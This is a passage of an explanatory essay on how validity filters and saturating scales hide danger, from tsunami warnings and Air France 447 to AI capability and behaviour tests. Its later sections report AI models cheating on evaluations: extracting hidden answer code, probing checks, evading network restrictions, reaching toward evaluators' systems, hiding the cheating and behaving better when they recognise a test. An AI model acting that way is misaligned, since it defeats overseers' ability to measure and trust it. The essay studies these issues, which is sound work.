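| 14:50 | Mj of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Buoy off Iwate | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | Buoys and coastal gauges | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m |

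At Miyako, in Iwate, the water rose at least 8.5 m, nearly three times the first forecast for that coast, before the waves cut off the data. Field surveys near the gauge at Ofunato, also in Iwate, later found traces of waves up to 16 m high. Around 20,000 people died or went missing. *JMA's Tsunami Warning for the 2011 Great Tohoku Earthquake* (2012) says the first warning was timely but the early forecasts greatly underestimated the wave heights.

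The agency's staff had no obvious reason to doubt the 7.9 estimate. Research had led them to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region, and the estimate fitted in both size and position. The board operator at Texas City also had no obvious reason to doubt his gauge, because it showed a falling level, as it had in earlier startups.

The slower calculation should have exposed the error after 15 minutes, but it failed too, because the shaking exceeded the range of most of Japan's broadband seismometers, which record the long waves. The first correction came from a satellite-positioned buoy about 10 km offshore, which recorded a rapid rise in sea level at around 15:10. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the agency used data from seismometers around the world to calculate a moment magnitude of 8.8, which it later revised to 9.0.

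The gap between 7.9 and 9.0 is 1.1 units, which corresponds to a factor of 10^(1.5 × 1.1), or about 45, in seismic moment. The two figures belong to different scales, so this factor shows how far wrong one would be in reading the 7.9 as a moment magnitude. The error in the wave heights was much smaller. If a fault's length, width and slip all grow in proportion, each grows by the cube root of 45, or about 3.6. How far the seabed lifts the water depends mainly on the slip, so the wave heights would be off by a similar factor, which is roughly the size of the error at Miyako.

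The Japan Meteorological Agency reports that a different calculation, which derives ground movement from accelerometers and examines several periods, reaches magnitude 8.8 within 140 seconds for this earthquake. This suggests that the instruments had recorded usable information before the three-minute warning went out and that a scale based on short waves left it out, so haste alone may not explain the error. However, the result comes from hindsight, and a method that works on one known earthquake may do worse on the next.

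No one knows how many people died because of the low forecasts. The agency accepts that some people may have delayed leaving because they concluded that the waves would not top the seawalls. It also suspects that its reports of the first small waves, such as "0.2 meters", did harm. Those readings were accurate, but people took them as a sign of how big the later waves would be.

### A worst case in place of a number

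The agency introduced a new system on 7 March 2013. *Tsunami Warning Improvement*, an outline by Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues at the agency, puts measures against underestimated magnitudes first among the changes. The first warning still goes out in about three minutes, but the computer now checks whether the magnitude might be too low. One check uses the long waves, and another uses the size of the area that shook strongly, which was about 700 km across in 2011 and about 300 km in a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in 2003. A large area of strong shaking is evidence of a large fault even when no single station records an unusual peak.

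If the checks suggest an underestimate, the agency bases its first warning on the largest earthquake considered possible in that area instead of the calculated magnitude. It describes the expected waves as "Huge" or "High", with no figure in metres, and adds that it expects a tsunami as large as that of 2011. It gives heights in metres after about 15 minutes, once it has a moment magnitude and observations of the sea. To obtain that magnitude reliably, the agency installed 80 broadband seismometers that can record very strong shaking without saturating. It also placed three pressure gauges on the seabed off the north-east coast.

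When the agency does give heights, it now uses five classes instead of eight and announces the top of the class, so an estimate of 3.5 m becomes "5 m". During a major tsunami warning, it also withholds coastal gauge readings of a metre or less and puts "Currently Observing" in the bulletin instead. Most filters hide high readings, but this one hides low readings that could reassure people too soon.

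Warnings based on the worst case will often turn out to be exaggerated, and people who evacuate for nothing may be slower to leave the next time. The agency replies that the first warning must not be too low, because a later, higher one may never arrive, for example if the power has failed. Asahi Shimbun's *Agency to issue tsunami warnings based on worst-case scenarios* reports that a meeting of outside experts could not settle whether first warnings should include heights, as some thought it more effective just to tell people to run to higher ground. The final design partly satisfies both sides by omitting the height when it is least reliable and giving one for ordinary earthquakes, where the quick magnitude works well.

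### The stall warning on Air France 447

A scale that flattens still produces a reading. A validity filter can remove the reading altogether, along with any alarm that depends on it.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Each probe is a forward-facing tube that senses the pressure of the oncoming air. When ice blocks the tube, the measured pressure drops and so does the calculated speed. French investigators worked out an example for this type of aircraft in cruise, in which ice could cut the indicated speed from 272 knots to 97. The aircraft's three speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed as it went.

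An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep. Vanes on the fuselage measure this angle, and the stall warning sounds when the highest valid measurement passes a threshold. To prevent false alarms when the air is too slow to align the vanes, the computers treat every angle of attack as invalid if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The warning cannot sound under those conditions.

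On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because all the measured speeds had become invalid. The warning had begun at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It stopped around the time the captain returned from his rest, when the aircraft was falling with its nose up at an angle of attack of about 40 degrees. Air was reaching the forward-facing probes from well below, which probably explains why the measured speed was so low. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned.

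For the crew, this reversed the meaning of the alarm. It stopped when they held the nose up, which kept the aircraft stalled, and sounded "STALL, STALL" again when they lowered it, which was the first step towards recovery. Like the worked examples at the start, the alarm had a foldover, because it was silent at a safe angle, sounded at a dangerous one and fell silent again when the danger was greatest.

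The filter did not cause the stall. The warning had already sounded for most of a minute without either pilot mentioning it, and by about 2:12 only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered. All 228 people on board died when the aircraft hit the sea, less than three minutes after the warning first stopped. If the filter misled anyone, it was most likely the captain. He had missed the start of the emergency and had to diagnose it from what he could see and hear, and the investigators judged that the warning's repeated stops and starts added to his confusion. Their conclusions dealt mainly with crew training and expectations, but Flying's *The final chapter* reports that the investigators also recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds.

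### Question marks at Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 were misjudging how much water covered the core. Readings from 52 thermocouples, each ending 15 cm above the fuel, could have revealed the error. A thermocouple is a pair of joined wires that produces a small voltage depending on temperature, and this type works up to about 1,100 °C. But the plant computer accepted readings only up to 371 °C (700 °F), a limit well above normal operating temperatures, and printed question marks for anything higher.

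Even at the reactor's full operating pressure, water boils at about 345 °C, so a working thermocouple above the 371 °C limit could not be sitting in water. The steam around it must have picked up extra heat from uncovered fuel. A row of question marks was therefore strong evidence that the core was running dry. But a question mark also looks like the sign of a broken instrument, and it looks the same at 400 °C as at 1,400 °C.

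Between 8 and 9 a.m., some four hours into the accident, an instrument engineer bypassed the computer and measured the thermocouple voltages by hand with a digital voltmeter. Several corresponded to temperatures above 1,200 °C. Such heat makes the thermocouples drift, neighbouring ones disagreed sharply, and the core was cooling while he worked from the centre outwards. Later tests indicated that all 52 thermocouples had failed in some way, and in 24 the wires appeared to have rejoined at a new point, so that they measured the temperature there instead. The readings were too unreliable to map the core accurately, but an error of a few hundred degrees made little difference to the more important question of whether the top of the core was far hotter than water could be.

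The computer was also limited in how fast it could report alarms. Its printer took 4.2 seconds for each alarm and could hold 1,365 in a queue, enough for about 96 minutes of printing. At one point it ran at least 161 minutes behind. To see current information, the operators cleared the queue 167 minutes into the accident, which erased every alarm from the 74th minute onwards. The core had begun to uncover at about the 115th minute. Like a Geiger counter with a long dead time, the printer could record isolated events but could not keep up with the burst that a serious accident produces.

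The plant's main digital recorder logged the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor only up to 327 °C, although the sensors could measure up to 343 °C. Simpler pen recorders in the control room kept plotting the temperature on paper, and analysts later used those charts to fill the gap.

### The ozone readings that NASA did not throw away

The best-known story about validity filters, that NASA's software discarded low ozone readings from the Nimbus-7 satellite as errors, is largely wrong. It began soon after May 1985, when Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe springtime loss of ozone above their station at Halley Bay. People told the story to explain why NASA had not reported the loss, though Nimbus-7 had been mapping ozone since 1978.

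Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician, kept hearing that NASA's software had deleted low ozone readings. He could find nobody to confirm it, so he wrote to NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) prints the reply from Richard McPeters, head of the team that processed the data. McPeters said the software never deleted a measurement. It flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure, as possibly wrong. Until 1983, nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low. McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague who had not been involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

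The limit existed because the software started from 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, as *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains. It needed these profiles because a satellite measures ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and many different vertical arrangements of ozone could produce the same light. The profiles' totals ran from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The flag therefore correctly indicated that the reading lay beyond the calibration range. The team later extended the range by extrapolating from the 200- and 250-unit profiles. The resulting profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but comparison with later maps showed that the errors in total ozone were not large.

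Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 data until mid-1984, when it noticed a sudden increase in flags and looked for an independent measurement. The ground station at the South Pole, which had a good record, wrongly showed a normal 300 units because its operators had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths. The station later withdrew the figure. Halley Bay's correct data were not in the archive that NASA used. The satellite team waited for the South Pole's October 1984 readings, which agreed with the satellite's. In December it submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman and his colleagues published first.

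Farman remembered it differently. In a British Library oral history, quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data while nobody was looking. He thought NASA had known of the low values since about January 1985, some months before his paper appeared. McPeters and Bhartia have an interest in giving an earlier date, but the conference summary supports them, because they submitted it a month before the date Farman gave. Schmidt, who had often told the popular version himself, concludes that poor communication between research groups caused more of the delay than trust in an algorithm did.

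Bhartia and McPeters note that a previous satellite had occasionally measured very low ozone over Antarctica from 1970 onwards, but nobody could tell whether the instrument or the atmosphere was the cause. In October 1983, one of Farman's co-authors wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia asking whether satellites could confirm ozone values of around 200 units. The letter went to a group that did not manage the satellite instruments. The group that managed them could not have answered immediately either, because the data for that month were still unprocessed.

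### What filters prevent, and how to build them better

Despite these cases, designers should keep validity filters. The ozone instrument made 50 million measurements a year. If transmission errors and electronic noise spoiled only one in 10,000, that would be 5,000 false values a year, or about 14 a day. People would soon ignore an alarm that responded to each one. On the A330, a stall warning that used its vane readings at any speed would give false alarms, and several crews in earlier incidents had already doubted real warnings.

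A filter that rejects extreme readings is usually right about a single one but can fail when they repeat. Suppose a fault produces an extreme reading once in 10,000 readings, and a real emergency begins once in a million. Faults then outnumber emergencies by a hundred to one, so rejecting a single extreme reading is nearly always correct. If the next reading is also extreme, the odds reverse. Two unrelated faults in a row have a probability of one in 100 million, whereas a real emergency normally persists, so the odds are now about a hundred to one that the danger is real. A filter that applies the same rule to every extreme reading, however many came before it, doesn't use this evidence.

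The calculation assumes that faults are independent, and many are not. A broken wire or a blocked probe can produce the same wrong value for hours. Persistence alone therefore cannot prove an emergency, but it justifies telling somebody. The number of rejected readings is also worth monitoring, and a jump in that number alerted the ozone team. Farman complained that the software should have reported each month how much data it had set aside, which would have taken almost no effort.

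Another improvement is to display the raw value and mark it as doubtful. At Three Mile Island, the operators would have learned more from "above 371 °C" than from a question mark, and more still from the actual figure. But a faulty sensor can produce a convincing number, so the mark needs to appear wherever the value does.

Latching, already common in gas detectors, suits alarms that can lose their input partway through an emergency. A latched stall warning would keep sounding through invalid measurements until the system obtained a valid angle of attack below the threshold. False alarms would also persist, so pilots would need a way to cancel them, and a confused crew might cancel a real warning.

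Designers need to choose the test for a valid reading as carefully as they design the alarm. Measured airspeed was a poor test for the A330's stall warning because a deep stall lowers measured airspeed. A switch that senses weight on the wheels could suppress false alarms on the ground without silencing the warning in the air, but it would not help if the angle-of-attack vanes became unreliable in flight for another reason.

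Finally, a system can treat an invalid reading as a warning. Japan's tsunami forecasters now do this when they suspect that a magnitude is too low, and issue the worst-case warning until they have a better measurement. This works well when a needless evacuation does far less harm than a late one and a better estimate arrives within 15 minutes. Shutting down a chemical plant at every sensor fault would be much more costly, and would give its operators a strong motive to bypass the alarm.

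## AI capability tests near the top of their range

AI developers use capability tests as safety monitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, and testers check whether each new model has reached them. The true value is the model's capability, and the reading is the estimate testers derive from its test results. The alarm threshold is the capability level that calls for stronger safeguards, so an estimate that is too low delays the alarm.

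A test score cannot exceed 100%, so it flattens as models improve, much as the older magnitude scales flatten for the largest earthquakes. Statisticians can convert the score into an ability estimate that has no upper limit. But the estimate becomes less precise near the top of the test's range, and the conversion magnifies the effect of any faults in the tasks.

### From passes and failures to an ability

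The usual conversion is a logistic model, which gives each task a difficulty b and each AI model an ability θ on the same scale. The probability p that the AI model completes the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When an AI model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time, and if three units higher, 95%. Statisticians estimate ability by choosing the value that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. If every task has difficulty 0, the estimate is θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks passed. An AI model that passes 73 tasks out of 100 has an estimated ability of about 1.

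Suppose the test has n such tasks. The number of passes varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). One extra unit of ability adds roughly np(1 − p) passes. Dividing the standard deviation by this number gives the standard error of the ability estimate, 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.20 at an ability of 0 and 0.47 at an ability of 3, as the table shows. The last two columns give the average result if five of the 100 tasks are impossible and the testers don't know it.

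| True ability | Expected passes | Standard error | Estimate with 5 impossible tasks | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 73 | 0.23 | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.31 | 1.63 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 95 | 0.47 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 98 | 0.75 | 2.63 | −1.37 |
| 5 | 99 | 1.23 | 2.82 | −2.18 |

Precision falls near the top of the range because the AI model fails so few tasks. At an ability of 3, it fails about five of the 100 tasks, and one failure more or less changes the estimate noticeably. At an ability of 5, it has a 51% chance of passing all 100, in which case the formula gives an infinite estimate and the testers know only that the model's ability is probably above some level.

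Harder tasks would restore the precision. A hundred sound tasks of difficulty 3 would again measure an ability of 3 with a standard error of 0.20. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) build a general model of this process for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI models. In their model, a task is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the strongest AI models, and less informative if its answer has leaked into training data. They assume that the cost of a new task rises at an increasing rate with difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. This is plausible, and it would mean that a test becomes more expensive to maintain just as precision matters most. But their equation for the noise in a score holds systematic error fixed, so it doesn't describe a bias that grows with ability.

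### Impossible tasks

A task may be impossible because its answer key is wrong, its instructions omit something essential or its software doesn't work. Such tasks hardly affect the estimated capability of a weak AI model, which would have failed many of them anyway, but they greatly lower the estimate for a very strong model, which would otherwise have passed nearly all of them.

The bias follows the same kind of curve as the worked example at the start. Let x be the true odds of passing a sound task, p/(1 − p). If 5% of tasks are impossible, the odds implied by the score are

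m = 0.95x/(1 + x/20).

This reading can approach 19 but never reach it, so the ability estimate always stays below ln 19, or about 2.94. An alarm set at an ability of 3 would never sound, however capable the AI model became.

The stated margin of error would not reveal the problem. At a true ability of 3, the testers would typically report an estimate of 2.25 with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.9, which excludes the true value. A longer test with the same share of impossible tasks would narrow that interval without correcting the estimate.

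Checking the failures of the strongest AI models is an efficient way to find impossible tasks. In the example, impossible tasks account for about one in ten failures for a model with an ability of 0, and nearly nine in ten for a model with an ability of 5. The check is easy to postpone because these failures look like ordinary limits of the model.

Some safety tests contain faulty tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test that staff had set up wrongly and that no model could solve, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The size of the bias depends on how common faulty tasks are, and one case doesn't show that.

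The opposite fault is a task that any AI model can pass, perhaps because the scoring program accepts wrong answers. If 5% of tasks are like this, they raise the estimate by 0.75 for a model with an ability of −3 but by only 0.05 for a model with an ability of 5, because a strong model would have passed most of them anyway.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a research organisation, measures AI ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may need far less time.

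METR first estimates how long an expert takes over each task. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts an AI model's chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, such a curve has the form

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of the horizon plays the part of ability, and the logarithm of the human time plays the part of difficulty.

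Suppose h is eight hours and β is 0.6. The AI model would then succeed on 86% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be 1.6 hours. The 80% horizon depends on β as well as h, so two AI models with the same 50% horizon can have quite different 80% horizons.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results for successive models. The 50% horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

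The interval around the estimate was very wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end of the interval is 2.5 doublings above the estimate, while the lower end is only 1.2 doublings below it. One would expect this asymmetry from a test with too few tasks that the model fails, because successes establish a minimum fairly well but failures are needed to establish a maximum. Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the estimate had jumped by chance.

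METR (2026) had already tried to fix the shortage of long tasks in January, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models. But 31 tasks is still a small sample, and a model with a horizon of 12 hours is likely to pass many of them.

Another weakness of long tasks is that their human completion times are more often guesses than measurements, according to Cotra, who works at METR. Each attempt to time someone on a week-long task takes a week of skilled work. Adding more long tasks won't necessarily fix the problem. If the guesses are all twice the real time, a horizon that rests mainly on those tasks will be about twice as long as it should be.

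Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still changed her mind because of it. In January she had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. An imprecise measurement can justify that revision, because even the low end of its interval was above the roughly five-hour horizon of the model that led in January.

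### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons from the same runs. The difference came from cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about hidden checks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents.

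| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt assumes something about what the model would have done honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task by permitted means, so the estimate is too low if the model sometimes cheated on tasks within its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Discarding it gives a sound estimate only if the discarded tasks resemble the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding left no data on several of the informative long tasks.

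The choice matters much more near the top of a test's range. Suppose testers detect eight cheating attempts on the 100 tasks of difficulty 0, first by a middling AI model and then by a strong one.

| Honest passes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures | Ability if cheating counts as failure | If discarded | If cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 42 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
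| 90 | 8 | 2 | 2.20 | 3.81 | 3.89 |

The choice changes the estimate by 0.32 for the middling AI model and by 1.69 for the strong one, about five times as much, although both cheated equally often. The strong model has only two honest failures, so its estimate depends largely on how testers classify the other eight tasks.

METR does not regard any of its three values as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development or had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The trend is a sensible guide to an ordinary model, but a safety test also needs to detect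 a model that departs from the trend.

If a test underestimates a model's time horizon, an alarm based on that estimate will sound late. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon were 40 hours, the top of the interval under the standard method, the estimate of 11.3 hours would be 1.8 doublings too low. At that rate, an alarm with an equally large error would sound about seven months late.

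### Do stronger models cheat more?

If stronger models cheated more often, the distortion would grow both because there were more cheating attempts and because each had a larger effect. AISI examined this in July 2026 by running five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, Help Net Security reports. All five cheated. Some looked up answers online, while others worked around network restrictions, probed the testing software or attacked systems unrelated to the task. The cheating rate did not correlate with capability, and AISI attributed it more to how developers had trained the models.

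Five models are too few to rule out a trend between capability and cheating. There are 120 ways to rank five models by how often they cheat. If cheating were unrelated to capability, this ranking would match the capability ranking exactly, or reverse it exactly, by chance about 1.7% of the time. Including rankings that differ from these by one swap between neighbours raises the figure to 8.3%, so only an exact match or reversal would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The 475 runs per model give a good estimate of each model's own cheating rate but don't make up for the small number of models. AISI's result is better evidence that training can outweigh capability than that capability has no effect.

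The count also includes only detected cheating. When asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating step, and when a model did consider whether an action was cheating, it sometimes went ahead anyway. AISI relies on both people and an AI monitor to review the records. It warns that more capable models might find unforeseen shortcuts or try harder to hide them, in which case the detected rate could stay level while the true rate rose.

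AISI's misconfigured test shows how an impossible task can encourage cheating. One model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If it had found an answer there unnoticed, testers would have recorded a pass on a task that nobody could solve, raising the capability estimate when an honest failure would have lowered it.

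### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) gives results for publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

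The longer tasks address the ceiling, and the open-ended ones address a bias in task selection. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but it can't easily check whether a research question was worth asking. A test limited to tasks a program can score therefore leaves out much of what researchers do.

In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten working days of access (METR, 2026).

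Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show that models are improving but not how fast, because nobody has established how much ability separates one grade from the next. They are also the opinions of a small group of experts. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist not described as involved in METR's work, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

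METR has also tried replacing pass-or-fail results with a continuous measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

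Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training further, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. METR estimated that human work costs about $2,500 per 1% improvement, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

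This measure doesn't hit a ceiling just because a model has passed every task. But METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and doubling it would change the comparison with every AI model. The contest's code was also highly optimised before the AI models began, so further gains were hard for anyone to find. The results are weak evidence of how the same models would do on a fresh problem.

### Does the gap between tests and real work grow?

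A model could have the time horizon METR reports and still be much less useful in an office than that number suggests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program scores all the work, the model never has to work with or against other agents, and few tasks involve a scarce resource or punish a mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But if these differences made real tasks harder by a fixed factor, the chart would overstate ability and still give the right rate of growth. The more important dispute is therefore whether that factor is growing.

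In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the gap between AI agents' benchmark results and their real-world performance is growing quickly. He compared benchmark-based forecasts with records that OpenAI and Google had published of agents' success on their own staff's research tasks. He calculated that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based forecasts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

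These multiples are larger than the evidence can support. Naam inferred the horizons on the benchmark side, which METR had not measured, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models published by the research group Epoch AI. He used a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The rule came from models METR had tested, but he applied it to models stronger than any of those. METR also times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. The full factor of ten would reduce the multiple of 33 to about three.

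His claim about growth is easier to examine, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two ranges of task length. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two rates gives rough time horizons for real work, with each group of tasks placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

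| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doublings in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

At METR's rate of one doubling every four months, either horizon would have doubled 1.75 times. The gap between real work and the benchmark trend therefore widened by a factor of about 1.3 for the 50% horizon and about 2.6 for the 80% horizon. Naam is right about the 80% horizon, on which he bases his argument, but the 50% horizon gives much weaker support for a growing gap.

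The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, and because impossible tasks distort them more. If 10% of the tasks that OpenAI's staff assigned were impossible as described, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have risen from about 15 minutes to 26, or 0.8 doublings. This would explain some of the shortfall, but not most of it. The comparison also assumes that the four-month trend continued through October, when the strongest models were already hard for METR to measure.

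The two horizons differ because the fitted curve became flatter. In March, doubling the length of a task reduced the chance of success more sharply than it did in October. One likely reason is that success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents handle some kinds of short task badly, longer horizons on other kinds of work won't raise overall success to 80%.

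There is also reason to expect the gap to grow. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and rewards are easiest to give where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have. Benchmarks also need checkable answers, so they may over-represent the work at which models improve fastest. METR's results on judgment-heavy tasks fit this explanation, but a single comparison with coding cannot establish that the gap is widening. Claude Opus 5.5's better grade for designing evaluations suggests that models are improving at judgment-heavy tasks too.

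### Which errors grow with ability

Impossible tasks and METR's standard treatment of cheating lower capability estimates, while undetected cheating and the selection of easily checked tasks raise them. The evidence that these errors grow with capability is stronger for some than for others.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Evidence that it grows with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Too few hard tasks | Wider interval, mostly on the high side | Strong: follows from the model, and METR's intervals have widened |
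| Impossible tasks | Too low | Follows from the model, but the size depends on how many there are |
| Guessed human times | Too high or too low | Likely, since guesses are more common for long tasks |
| Cheating scored as failure | Too low if the model could have succeeded honestly | Each attempt matters more near the top, but AISI found no rise in the rate |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | Each attempt matters more near the top, but nobody knows the true rate |
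| Tasks easier to check than real work | Too high as a guide to real work | Moderate at 80% success, weak at 50% |

Errors in opposite directions will not reliably cancel. The share of impossible tasks depends on the people who write the test, and the rate of cheating depends largely on how a developer trained the model. Two models of equal ability could therefore receive very different estimates. A low estimate can still be dangerous even if models do worse at everyday research than on benchmarks, because some dangerous tasks resemble the benchmarks more than they resemble office work. Breaking into a computer system, for instance, has a clear goal, and an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

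## AI models that recognise safety tests

In addition to capability tests, which measure what an AI model can do, developers run behaviour tests, which measure how often a model does something wrong when it has the opportunity, such as cheating on a task, bypassing a restriction or misleading a user. The true value is the rate at which the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and the reading is the rate testers observe. These can differ because a model, unlike radiation, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

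### How recognition changes the measured rate

Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests. Let p be its misbehaviour rate when it doesn't recognise the test, and q its rate when it does. The measured rate is then

m = (1 − a)p + aq.

If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, its true misbehaviour rate is p. Subtracting p from m gives the bias,

a(q − p).

If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, q is smaller than p and the test understates the danger; if it behaves worse, the test overstates the danger. The bias disappears if the model recognises no tests or behaves the same way whether or not it recognises them.

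Suppose q is 2%. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use and recognises 20% of its tests has a measured rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. A more capable successor misbehaves 20% of the time and recognises 90% of its tests, so its measured rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. The measured rate has more than halved even though the true rate has doubled. The table fills in three models between these two, with p and a rising in even steps.

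| True rate p | Share recognised a | Measured rate m | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 8.4% | −1.6 points |
| 12.5% | 0.375 | 8.6% | −3.9 points |
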